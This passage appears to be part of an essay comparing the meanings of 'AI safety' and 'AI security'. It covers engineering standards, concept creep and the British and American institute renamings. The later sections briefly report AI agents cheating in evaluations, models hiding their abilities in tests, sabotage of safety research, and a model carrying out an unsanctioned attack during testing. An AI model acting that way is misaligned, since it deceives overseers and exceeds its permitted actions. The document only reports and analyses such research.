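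Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the concept of AI safety should serve two purposes. It should explain why the projects that everyone regards as AI safety research belong together, and it should help to reduce harm from AI. They use these purposes to compare the Safety Conception with two narrower ones. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the "Engineering Conception" limits it to research that uses the methods of safety engineering.

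On the first purpose, they point out that the field includes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and technical work on detecting unusual inputs. The two share no method, but both aim to prevent harm. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophical work, and the Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of the technical work, since most of it consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe.

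On the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, one for each conception. The broad community chooses projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The others do the same, but only after ruling out projects that aren't about future catastrophes or don't use engineering methods. If *P* is the set of all possible projects, *R* is the smaller set that passes a community's filter, and *h(p)* is the harm that project *p* would prevent, then

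$$\max_{p \in R} h(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \in P} h(p)$$

The best project on the shorter list can't be better than the best on the longer one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't use this formula, but it captures much of their reasoning. It also makes clear that the argument assumes the broad community estimates *h* well and acts on the estimates. A real community might be bad at comparing biased hiring with a small chance of a pandemic, and a narrower group that knew one kind of harm thoroughly might prevent more of it. Including a project in the field also doesn't guarantee that anyone will rank it on its merits. The argument shows that excluding projects by definition is a disadvantage if everything else is equal, but it doesn't show that a broad word would produce good priorities.

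Their more practical points don't depend on an ideal community. If two teams run similar experiments on existing models, and only one describes its results as lessons for future systems, then only that team is doing AI safety research under the Catastrophic Conception. That team will usually be one that already accepts the Catastrophic Conception, so the definition keeps out people who disagree with it. They also worry that a company could talk about safety, meaning only distant catastrophes, while resisting effective rules on its current products.

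The Safety Conception clearly counts case (b) as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly include preventing AI from enabling large-scale terrorism, and research to stop a model from helping with a single poisoning would also count, because the harm does not have to be catastrophic.

The broad meaning covers the harm in case (e) but not the whole dispute. Bias is one of their main examples of a harm that the field should stop treating as marginal, and they conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But they also say that safety research generally assumes that an outcome is harmful and measurable. With a hiring tool, people may dispute that assumption. The makers may say that it picks the best candidates, while the rejected applicants say that it discriminates. Research on how to reduce the gap between groups is safety research. Research on whether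 the gap is unfair may not be, and work on what the company owes the applicants is mainly about justice.

Their conclusion also does not by itself make the case for a single public body. They are defining a field of research, which can include thousands of people who each choose their own problem. An institute has a limited budget and staff, so taking on one harm may mean neglecting another. But they also argue that a field's boundaries affect which experts are invited into policy discussions, and that argument applies fairly directly to governments.

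### Does a word for everything direct anyone?

Critics can object that a word covering every harm doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The 2023 definition of AI safety includes physical, psychological, social and economic harm to anyone from one person to the whole world, so an official who reads it still can't tell whether to hire a chemist, a psychologist or a statistician who studies discrimination. Lin and colleagues suggest that "safety" gained this broad scope in international discussion partly because some possible AI disasters are extremely grave. If so, fear of a few very serious risks helped extend the word to many smaller ones.

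One reply is that the broad meaning does exclude some things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that their definition is "so liberal as to be trivial", and answer that much ethical work on AI isn't about reducing harm. Their examples include work on who may legitimately hold power, on transparency as valuable in itself, and on how AI could help people flourish, for instance through new forms of political representation. This answers the objection that the word has no boundary, but the official still has far more work than she can do.

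Harding and Kirk-Giannini's answer to a related worry, that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risks, is more useful to her. They reply that such risks would lose only their automatic priority, and would still come first if work on them prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not. Someone who suspects the opposite can still accept their definition, because the dispute is about evidence and not about what "safety" means. On this view, a definition only determines which harms the field covers, and somebody has to set the priorities separately.

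UK AISI did roughly this in its first year. *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, says the institute focused particularly on "the gravest of risks", which they regarded as the responsibility of governments. It had tested 16 models, and its evaluations covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. Its staff evidently knew what to work on even under one of the broadest official definitions of AI safety. The institute set these priorities before it dropped "safety" from its name.

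A problem with this reply is that when an institute narrows a broad word through its priorities, outsiders can't tell from the word what has been left out. The 2023 paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate. Ilott and Leung mention effects on society but not bias or discrimination. Work on those two may have continued as part of the work on society, but the rejected applicant in case (e) would have no way to tell, even though the official definition plainly covers the harm they suffered.

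Readers may also understand "safety" more narrowly than the writer intends. Qi and colleagues' worry about "AI safety" rules that leave out attackers is especially relevant here, because people who use the word broadly are the most likely to assume that it already covers attackers. The UK government reduced this risk by defining both words and saying that the institute would cover both, but ministers' speeches and newspaper headlines rarely include definitions.

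## The case for a narrower "safety": the engineering and product meaning

Long before any government set up an AI institute, safety engineers used "safety" to mean freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, to property or to the environment. People who prefer this narrower meaning think "AI safety" should mean the same thing for AI systems, and that unfair hiring or damage to democracy should have other names and other specialists. Their best argument is that an inspector can check whether a machine is safe in this sense, which is much harder when the word covers every harm.

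The definition depends heavily on "unacceptable". In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations for people who draft technical standards, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on society's current values. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which ISO/IEC regards as a misunderstanding. It advises writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet".

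This definition limits the kind of harm but not its cause. A wrong drug dose (case a) is a safety failure, and so, on the wording alone, is a poisoning with a chatbot's help (case b), since both damage somebody's health. The rejected applicant in case (e) lost a chance at a job, which isn't on the list. Neither is the theft of a model's weights (case c), at least until someone uses them to hurt people. Case (d) depends on what the agent does after breaking in. Reading files wouldn't harm anyone's health, but shutting down a hospital's ventilators would.

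Engineers don't entirely agree on the list of harms either. IEC (2004), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, counts damage to property or the environment only where it leads to injury or ill health in people. The list has also grown. ISO/IEC (1990), the first edition of the guide, noted that the degree of risk society accepts can change, and defined harm as physical injury or damage to health or property, without mentioning the environment. AI researchers were therefore not the first to widen the meaning of "safety".

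### Putting a number on "acceptable"

An inspector can't apply the definition until someone decides what risk is acceptable. IEC 61508, a standard for electrical, electronic and software-based safety systems, gives engineers a procedure for deciding this. They use the standard for equipment such as railway signals and the emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants.

IEC's 2004 guide explains the procedure with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which identifies what could hurt the operator and what has to happen to prevent it. When the cover has risen 5 mm, the motor must cut out and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The engineers then carry out a risk assessment to decide how reliable this mechanism has to be. That depends on how bad the injury would be, from a bruise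 to the loss of a hand, and on how often someone lifts the cover.

Engineers express the required reliability as one of four safety integrity levels. In an example from IEC (2022), an accident would kill one person about every ten years if nothing prevented it. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80, which means that it fails in one dangerous situation out of 80, changes the frequency to

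$$\frac{1}{10\ \text{years}} \times \frac{1}{80} = \frac{1}{800\ \text{years}}$$

Level 1 covers reductions by a factor of 10 to 100. Each further level raises both limits tenfold, up to 100,000 at level 4. Higher levels also require more rigorous engineering, because many dangerous failures come from design mistakes rather than worn-out parts. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, in which 44% of the primary causes lay in the specification, the description of what the system had to do. Nobody can calculate whether one death in 800 years is acceptable, but the figure gives people who disagree a specific risk to discuss.

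The calculation assumes that nobody is trying to cause the dangerous situation. By this calculation, the output filter that fails once in 10,000 random tries would reach the top of level 3, although it offers little protection against an attacker with a script. IEC 61508 accordingly leaves out precautions against unauthorised people who interfere with a safety system. A third edition, which The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects in early 2027, will probably address attackers only in hazard analysis. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* requires engineers to consider malicious acts in that analysis but leaves the defences to separate security standards.

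### What makes a product safe

Product-safety law uses "safe" in much the same way. Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, a consumer product is judged under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, and minimal risks compatible with that use are allowed. IEC notes that regulators also rely on international standards to decide what they can reasonably expect of a manufacturer.

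Suppose a company makes a robot lawnmower that uses a camera and a trained image classifier to steer around obstacles. Under ISO/IEC's procedure, the manufacturer first identifies the likely users and anyone else the mower could affect, including small children. It then describes the intended use, cutting an empty lawn, and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as an owner letting the mower run while children play barefoot. Forbidding this in the manual isn't enough, because ISO/IEC expects designers to plan for predictable behaviour. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates the risk and reduces it until it is tolerable.

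ISO/IEC also sets the order in which the manufacturer should try remedies. A safer design comes first, such as a blade set too far inside the mower's body for a foot to reach. Guards and protective devices come next, such as a sensor that stops the blade when someone lifts the mower. Warnings come last, since people may not follow them.

Safety in this sense is a property of the whole machine in its surroundings, so it makes little sense to ask whether the classifier alone is safe. A mower with a mediocre classifier can be safe if a simple bumper switch cuts the motor in time, and a slow brake can make a mower dangerous even if its classifier is excellent.

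Narrow safety also includes some kinds of bias. If the mower's camera recognised people with dark skin less reliably, the mower would be more likely to injure them, which would be a safety problem. If the mower sent photographs of the garden to advertisers, that would be a privacy problem rather than a safety problem.

"Misuse" means something different here from what it usually means in AI policy. The ISO/IEC guide defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, and its examples are the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. It's unclear whether this includes the person in case (b). Some people will predictably ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, but the definition was plainly meant to cover users who might hurt themselves or others by accident.

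### Concept creep

AI researchers and governments now use "safety" for much more than this. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces the change. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for instance, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It later crept vertically to include one-off or unintentional acts, and horizontally to include adults in workplaces and behaviour online.

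Fearnley and Habli use the safety-science definition of "safety" as the baseline for measuring how far the word's meaning has moved. They chose it because many researchers see AI safety as an extension of safety science, international standards already use the definition, and the field broadly agrees on what it means. They acknowledge that safety scientists have other definitions too. Traditionally, the harms were mostly direct and physical, such as death, burns and broken bones, but they also included severe psychological injury, damage to infrastructure and, increasingly, pollution. Safety researchers also studied less obvious dangers, such as a crowded cockpit display that slows a pilot's reactions.

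The first horizontal change is to include systemic injustice, meaning harm to whole communities and institutions. Fearnley and Habli's examples include the British definition of 2023 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that argued in the same year for an "expansive" definition covering discriminatory hiring algorithms, the erosion of democratic institutions and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. Alondra Nelson and Seth Lazar similarly wrote in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. Fearnley and Habli claim that earlier safety engineers treated injustice as a secondary concern, not that they were indifferent to it.

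The other horizontal change adds existential risk, the possibility that future AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. This is harder to see as a new kind of harm, since extinction would kill everyone, and engineers have always counted death as a harm. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. That part of the concern is new, but the fear that AI might kill people still fits the old definition.

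This result also depends on their starting point. If they had measured from the early field of AI safety, existential risk would have been part of the subject from the beginning, and chatbots that give bad medical advice would be the later addition.

Vertical creep mainly concerns health. Engineers counted severe psychological damage, such as trauma, as harm, and AI researchers have added anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots. Some now want safety tests of language models to include effects on users' mental health. The EU AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause psychological harm, but it does not define the term. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change partly to concern for vulnerable users, because a conversation that would not bother most people might harm someone who is already depressed. Product safety already addressed some of this concern, since ISO/IEC expects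 manufacturers to consider consumers at greater risk because of age, illness or disability.

Fearnley and Habli attribute the widening mainly to the technology. Older systems usually followed fixed rules in one industry, which limited the harm they could do. A nuclear plant has well-defined boundaries, while a chatbot can talk to millions of people about anything. They also call the scope of safety "inherently political", because funding and regulation depend on it. Their evidence is a selection of documents and statements, which shows that people use the word this broadly but not how many do.

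They identify two benefits. The first is that people who manage risk have to think about a system's effects on society as well as its data and code, and about how different risks combine. The second is that when "safety" could refer to many harms, a developer has to specify which ones its safety case covers, who would suffer them and why the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular context. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), the nuclear, defence and automotive industries, among others, have relied on safety cases for six decades.

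The main drawback Fearnley and Habli describe is conflict within the field. After the British summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers in their jobs. Both worried that the field would take on too much and that the word would become vague. Existential risk has caused a separate dispute, because some researchers who work on safe AI don't want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, movements that have promoted the subject.

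A vague definition of "safety" also makes it easier to exaggerate progress. Fearnley and Habli cite work on "safetywashing", in which developers present improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. If "safety" includes every good quality, a more accurate model is automatically a safer one, and nobody can weigh accuracy against safety.

Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the change is progress or regress. They warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the word useless in practice, but that keeping the traditional definition could miss many of the real harms of AI. They advise researchers, companies and policymakers to state which meaning they are using.

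### Separating alignment from safety

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) wants AI developers to return to the engineers' meaning of safety, which she separates from both security and alignment. Alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf treats this as a type of system requirement, a statement of what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves. Safety means preventing a system from harming its environment, and a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its makers intended. A robot lawnmower that cuts every corner of the lawn meets its requirement, but its blade can still injure a child's foot.

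Khlaaf argues that confusing the two has let developers claim to have dealt with safety when they have only made a system do what they wanted. An alignment researcher could answer that people also value not being hurt, so a properly aligned mower would avoid the child. Khlaaf replies that good intentions don't remove the need for a risk assessment, because a complex system can fail in unforeseen ways even when its specification is meant to prevent harm.

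Khlaaf uses the target test to separate safety from security. She applies it to red teaming, which in computer security means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the term for prompting a model to produce harmful outputs and then updating the model. Khlaaf says this is a safety exercise because it explores harms the model might cause, and that "stress testing" would probably be a better name. The two categories still overlap, since she treats a security threat as one type of hazard that a safety assessment can include. In 2024, Qi and colleagues listed her three-way split alongside rival definitions and worried that the disagreement might obscure the goals of risk management.

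Khlaaf's concept of safety is also broader than the IEC's. The second most serious of the four categories on her severity scale includes discrimination or manipulation that may result in mental or physical harm. In one of her examples, a classifier trained on too few images of darker skin could mistake a cancer for something harmless. She rates this hazard critical in severity and probable in frequency.

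### A model with no fixed use

The engineers' method starts from a particular use, which makes it hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. The lawnmower's manufacturer could list the likely users and hazards because a lawnmower has one use, cutting grass. A company that releases a general-purpose model can't make a comparable list, and so can't begin the hazard analysis, because people may use the same model to look up a drug dose, screen job applicants or run commands on a network. If mistakes in specifications are already a leading cause of failures in ordinary control systems, a system with no specification is at greater risk.

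Khlaaf accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that a general model has too many uses for its safety to be evaluated as a whole, so assessors should evaluate each intended use separately. She borrows the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions in which a vehicle can operate properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in heavy rain. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. For an AI system, she would have assessors specify the application, the users, the ways data enters and leaves the system, the groups it might disadvantage, and the assets that need protection.

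Engineers can also avoid relying on the model. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe three arrangements from a draft technical report on the subject. A simpler system without AI can take over when it detects danger, as the mower's bumper switch does. A supervising function can restrict the AI to actions known to be safe. Where neither is possible, several differently built AI components can check one another. For example, an agent with access to a company's network could work under a supervising function that blocks every command outside a short list.

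These answers work best for a company that builds a particular product on a general model. They work less well for whoever releases the model, especially if anyone can download the weights and choose the use later. The coming edition of IEC 61508 may not help much with this problem. According to the scope BSI published, the draft applies to one class of AI software, and to a second only with extra requirements from another document. It mentions a third only in connection with the hardware that runs the software.

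Evaluators who don't know how a model will be used can still specify a hazard and test for it, for example by asking whether the model would help anyone make a particular weapon. This resembles UK AISI's tests of dual-use capabilities. It gives the engineers only part of what they need, because they define risk as a combination of severity and probability, and the probability depends on how many people would try and what else they would need to succeed. Khlaaf calls estimating such probabilities an open problem for AI, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

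## The case for "security" as the leading word

Defence and intelligence agencies tend to start from a threat, such as a weapon or a hostile state, and ask what might make it worse. A model with no fixed use is less of a problem for them than for a product engineer, because they can ask whether it could help someone make a nerve agent without first listing its users. This is one attraction of "security" as the main word for what governments do about AI. People who prefer it also argue that governments exist to protect the country, and that using the word keeps officials out of disputes about what a chatbot may say.

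### The British statement of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He gave Parliament his reasons ten days later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Kyle first argues that AI can deliver economic growth only if the country deals with the risks. He then calls national security, alongside protecting citizens from crime, a "driving principle" of the British approach to AI, and gives this as his reason for renaming the institute.

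He writes that the institute concentrates on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples are people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He adds that its work doesn't centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and names other programmes in his department that deal with bias.

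The strongest argument for leading with "security" is probably about speech. A state body that tests a chatbot for political bias has to decide what an unbiased answer looks like. If it reports its findings to the company before release, the company may treat them as instructions. Even someone who wants less biased chatbots might not want a minister's staff to decide which answers count as unbiased. Testing whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent raises this problem far less, since nearly everyone agrees which answer is worse. Such a test is also more likely to survive a change of government. Checking a model's advice on weapons may take secret knowledge that only governments have, whereas a university can study a hiring tool.

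The argument from the duty of governments is weaker than it sounds, because ministers evidently find either word adequate for that duty. In the UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle describes the main job of any government as "ensuring its citizens are safe and protected". Presenting his Budget in October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, called safeguarding national security the first duty of any government, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in a speech that month that "Our first responsibility is to keep our country safe", as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports. The duty gives ministers a reason to put grave dangers first, but it doesn't settle what to call them. Governments also inspect medicines, and a patient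 who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot (case a) might reasonably expect some protection too.

The word "security" also does not reliably end disputes about speech. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, from June 2025, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Kyle's press release promises protection from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which a future minister could easily read as a reason to police political falsehoods. Kyle's explicit sentence about speech does more to prevent this than the new name does.

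His claim is also modest. He renamed a single institute and said that colleagues elsewhere in the department would work on bias. That division of labour is defensible, but it doesn't show that "security" should replace "safety" as the name for the whole field, where there may be nobody to work on what the narrower word leaves out.

### Three things that "AI security" can mean

Officials use "AI security" for at least three different activities, which often appear in the same announcement.

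| Meaning | What people protect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System security | An AI system, its data and its weights | Stopping thieves from copying a model (c) |
| National security sense | A country and its citizens, from threats that AI creates or strengthens | Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon (b) |
| AI for defence | Anything worth defending, with AI as the tool | Using a model to find flaws in a hospital's software before attackers do |

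Kyle mainly uses "security" in the sense of national security. In all his examples, AI is the criminal's or attacker's tool, and the victims are people outside the system. He touches on system security only when he lists the institute's partners, which include the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He describes the NCSC as the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI".

In the name of another partner, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, "AI security" covers both the threat from AI and the use of AI against threats. Marsh, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the government's announcement of the laboratory, which had around £8 million of funding and was meant to assess AI's effect on national security. Officials expected AI to amplify existing cyber threats, but also to produce better tools for cyber defence and help intelligence agencies collect and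 analyse information.

Fraud and child sexual abuse are not national security matters in the usual sense, which is presumably why Kyle mentions crime separately. His examples all involve a person who means harm. A reader might conclude that he has adopted the cause test, and that the institute will study attacks and leave accidents to others.

But near the end of the statement, Kyle cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and writes that risks may come not only from malicious people misusing AI models, "but from the models themselves". He says that nobody yet knows the full extent of these risks, that the country can't afford to ignore them, and that the institute will be critical to this work. The unprompted break-in in case (d) therefore falls within the institute's remit.

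Kyle's "security" covers grave threats to the country, whatever their cause, so it is close in meaning to broad safety. Help with a biological weapon was a safety problem under the government's 2023 definitions and became a security problem in 2025, although the same institute studied it. Kyle's term differs from broad safety in leaving out lesser or disputed harms.

### How the statement sounds to a security engineer

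Security engineers already used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack, as did Lin and colleagues and the experts Axios interviewed in the month of the renaming. Someone used to that meaning would expect an AI security institute to guard weights against theft, look for poisoned training data, and test whether an intruder could take over a company's agent. Of the items on Kyle's list, only cyber-attacks would sound familiar, and there the concern is AI helping the attacker. An official who asked a security firm for "AI security" might get well-protected servers when they wanted to know whether the model would help someone poison people.

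The UK AI Security Institute does some security work in the engineers' sense of the word. Its publications include work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, a study of how easily attackers can poison training data, and a project with the NCSC on adapting methods for reporting software bugs to failures of AI safeguards. But most of its tests are of what a model could do to the world, so "security" in the engineers' sense describes the smaller part of its work.

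By the autumn of 2026 the security trade was using "AI security" loosely too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* covers the use of frontier models to find flaws in government systems, procedures for containing AI agents that cause incidents, and possible legal changes to deal with "loss-of-control" risks. Richard Wainwright, an executive at the identity-management company Okta, welcomed the focus on AI security, then said that "safety must be built into the infrastructure" and that ministers should consider kill switches for agents. Professional Security reports that James Mackay, who runs the security-training company MetaCompliance, saw the Budget as funding mostly national cyber defence. Neither executive objected that the word was being stretched, though two people can't speak for a profession.

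### The American name, with neither word

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), a name that drops "safety" without adding "security". He wanted it to be "a standards place", where people would go voluntarily for analysis and standards, according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* notes the removal of "safety" but adds that Lutnick had indicated he would not abandon safety concerns.

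"Security" is nevertheless the main word in the centre's mandate, and "safety" doesn't appear in its list of tasks. The Department of Commerce wants the centre to help "measure and improve the security of AI systems", which means system security. It also wants the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Another task, looking for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, involves both meanings, because a flaw in such a system is also a danger to the country that uses it.

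The word "demonstrable" marks a difference from Britain. Kyle wanted his institute to study risks from the models themselves even though nobody yet knew how large those risks were, whereas an American official could have read "demonstrable" as a reason to leave them alone. Some of these risks have since become easier to demonstrate. By autumn 2026 the centre had published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, and NIST, the national standards agency that houses it, had posted its advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

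Commentators disagreed about how much the first renaming meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented it as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised both that the centre would hold AI systems to national security standards and that those standards would no longer limit innovators.

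Later American documents kept "security" as the subject. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and he says in its opening section that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but raises new national security considerations. US CAISI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing before and after release and research aimed at "strengthening AI security", according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

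In late September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, though the order keeps the existing statutory definition for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. US CAISI also has a longer name, given in the title of its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tasks on that page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and they still cover the "security" of these systems and risks to "national security".

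### Did the work change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But the release also announced a new criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office, and said that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" from that day. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that these would "continue to be" a driving principle. The two versions can't both be quite right, and the institute's publications offer a way to check them.

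Each of the four evaluation areas from 2023 has produced work since the renaming.

| Evaluation area in 2023 | Subjects of publications since the renaming |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber-attacks by new models, biological AI tools, fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| Societal impacts | Political persuasion, chatbots as a source of information for voters, flattery of users, productivity at work |
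| System safety and security | Jailbreaks against well-defended models, poisoned training data, filtering dangerous material out of training data |
| Loss of control | Self-replication, sabotage of safety research, models that hide their abilities in tests, monitoring of coding agents |

On this evidence Kyle was mostly right. Nobody closed an area of research for lacking a link to security, and the research included a study of whether chatbots flatter their users, which has little obvious connection to national defence.

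His claim that the institute had "always focussed on" these priorities needs qualifying. Weapons and cybercrime were among the 2023 priorities, but fraud and child sexual abuse were not. The renaming came with new work on those two crimes, for which the government had to set up the criminal misuse team. The institute went on to publish a way of measuring how much models help with fraud, and its approach to AI-generated abuse material.

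The AI Security Institute's work on alignment and control has also visibly grown, though the word "security" fits it less well. All four posts that the institute files under "Control", its label for methods of overseeing AI systems that might be misaligned, date from after the renaming. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants for alignment research, totalling £27 million. Its website now lists alignment, control and autonomy separately from cyber misuse. Kyle covered these subjects in a single sentence near the end of his statement. The growth probably has more to do with the progress of AI agents than with the new name, since the institute was already planning work on loss of control in August 2024.

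Bias seems to be the only part of the 2023 plan that is missing. No title on the institute's list mentions bias or discrimination, either before or after February 2025. Titles are a crude guide to what researchers do, and some studies of society may touch on the subject. But if the list is representative, the institute had already made the choice that Kyle's sentence described, and the renaming made it public.

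The word "security" has not stopped UK AISI from publishing, despite the worry that security work brings secrecy. The institute posted at least five items in October 2026, including one on why an Anthropic model had carried out an unsanctioned attack during the institute's own testing. The American centre has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, and the Associated Press reports in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it has stopped publishing its research, though it has issued advice on incidents. Two bodies are too few to settle whether security work brings secrecy.

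### Where the money went

The British government's funding announcement of 24 October 2026 shows more change than the publications do. The government promised UK AISI £120 million on top of the £240 million the institute had received in the *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. The institute's share supports its testing and research, so it continues work begun under the old name.

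Much of the rest would pay for AI as a tool of defence. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the package included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents to strengthen cyber defences, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £100 million for a new biosecurity laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Together these come to £230 million, nearly twice the new money for UK AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the biosecurity money first under the heading "AI Security".

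Anyone who approved of the 2025 renaming because it focused the government on dangers *from* AI should be a little worried that ministers can now announce spending on tests of dangerous models and spending on more AI under the same heading. A rising "AI security" budget no longer shows which of the two is growing. The two can support each other, since defenders who know what a model can do may use it to fix flaws before intruders find them. But a model that is good at finding flaws can help an intruder as well as the government, so buying one may call for more testing.

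The word "security" has been used to cover accidents too. The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". Under the cause test, these would be safety problems unless someone had directed the agent to cause harm. Narayan likewise spoke of "failures or malicious use" together when he announced plans to strengthen the country's defences, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

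### What reporters still call it

News agencies have largely kept the word "safety" for both bodies. The Associated Press used "US center for AI safety" in its headline of 8 November 2026, more than a year after the American institute had dropped "safety" from its name. The story described the centre's job as assessing the safety of new AI products and compared this to government crash tests of cars. That is product safety, which is quite far from the centre's mandate on weapons and adversaries. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, from October, also describes the centre as evaluating models "for safety and capabilities".

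Reports on the British institute follow the same pattern. In *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, published in The Straits Times, Agence France-Presse described the October money as funding for "artificial intelligence safety" and gave the institute's new name. The Indian Express reported that the AI Security Institute was working with the US government and developers to assess the safety of new models.

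A few stories in English don't prove a general rule, and habit may explain part of the wording. But "security testing" would mislead many readers, who would picture someone checking a model for weaknesses that hackers could use. Reporters have no shorter phrase than "safety testing" for officials checking whether a model is dangerous. Specialists also switch between the words. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call UK AISI "a security research body", but also discuss its part in the safe development of AI and urge it to become a hub for research on "AI safety topics". Narayan, whose government had made "security" the leading word, said that the new biosecurity laboratory would help Britain to lead the world "in AI safety and security".

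## The case for using both words: "safe, secure and trustworthy"

Narayan avoided choosing between the words by speaking of "AI safety and security". American and international officials had been doing the same since 2023, usually adding a third word to promise AI that would be "safe, secure and trustworthy". The argument for using both words is that a writer leaves nothing out and doesn't have to settle how they differ.

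The argument is better than it may look, because it works under either of the main tests. The two tests disagree about help with a weapon (case b) and the power cut that corrupts a model's weights, but each puts all four kinds of harm in the grid under one word or the other, so the two words together always cover the same ground:

$$\text{Safety}_{\text{cause}} \cup \text{Security}_{\text{cause}} = \text{Safety}_{\text{target}} \cup \text{Security}_{\text{target}}$$

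A company that must make its model both safe and secure therefore has to guard against all four, whichever test it uses. The choice of test matters once the two words carry different duties or are handled by different offices.

The equation doesn't hold for every definition. The hiring tool in case (e) falls outside "safety" in the engineers' sense, and it falls outside "security" because nobody has attacked it. A third word could cover such cases. *The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele of the University of Toronto, gives an example from airports, which introduced full-body scanners in the 2000s to make flying safer and more secure. The scanners compromised passengers' privacy, and airports used even more intrusive methods disproportionately on some groups. A passenger could believe that the scanner worked and still have good reason not to trust the people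 running it.

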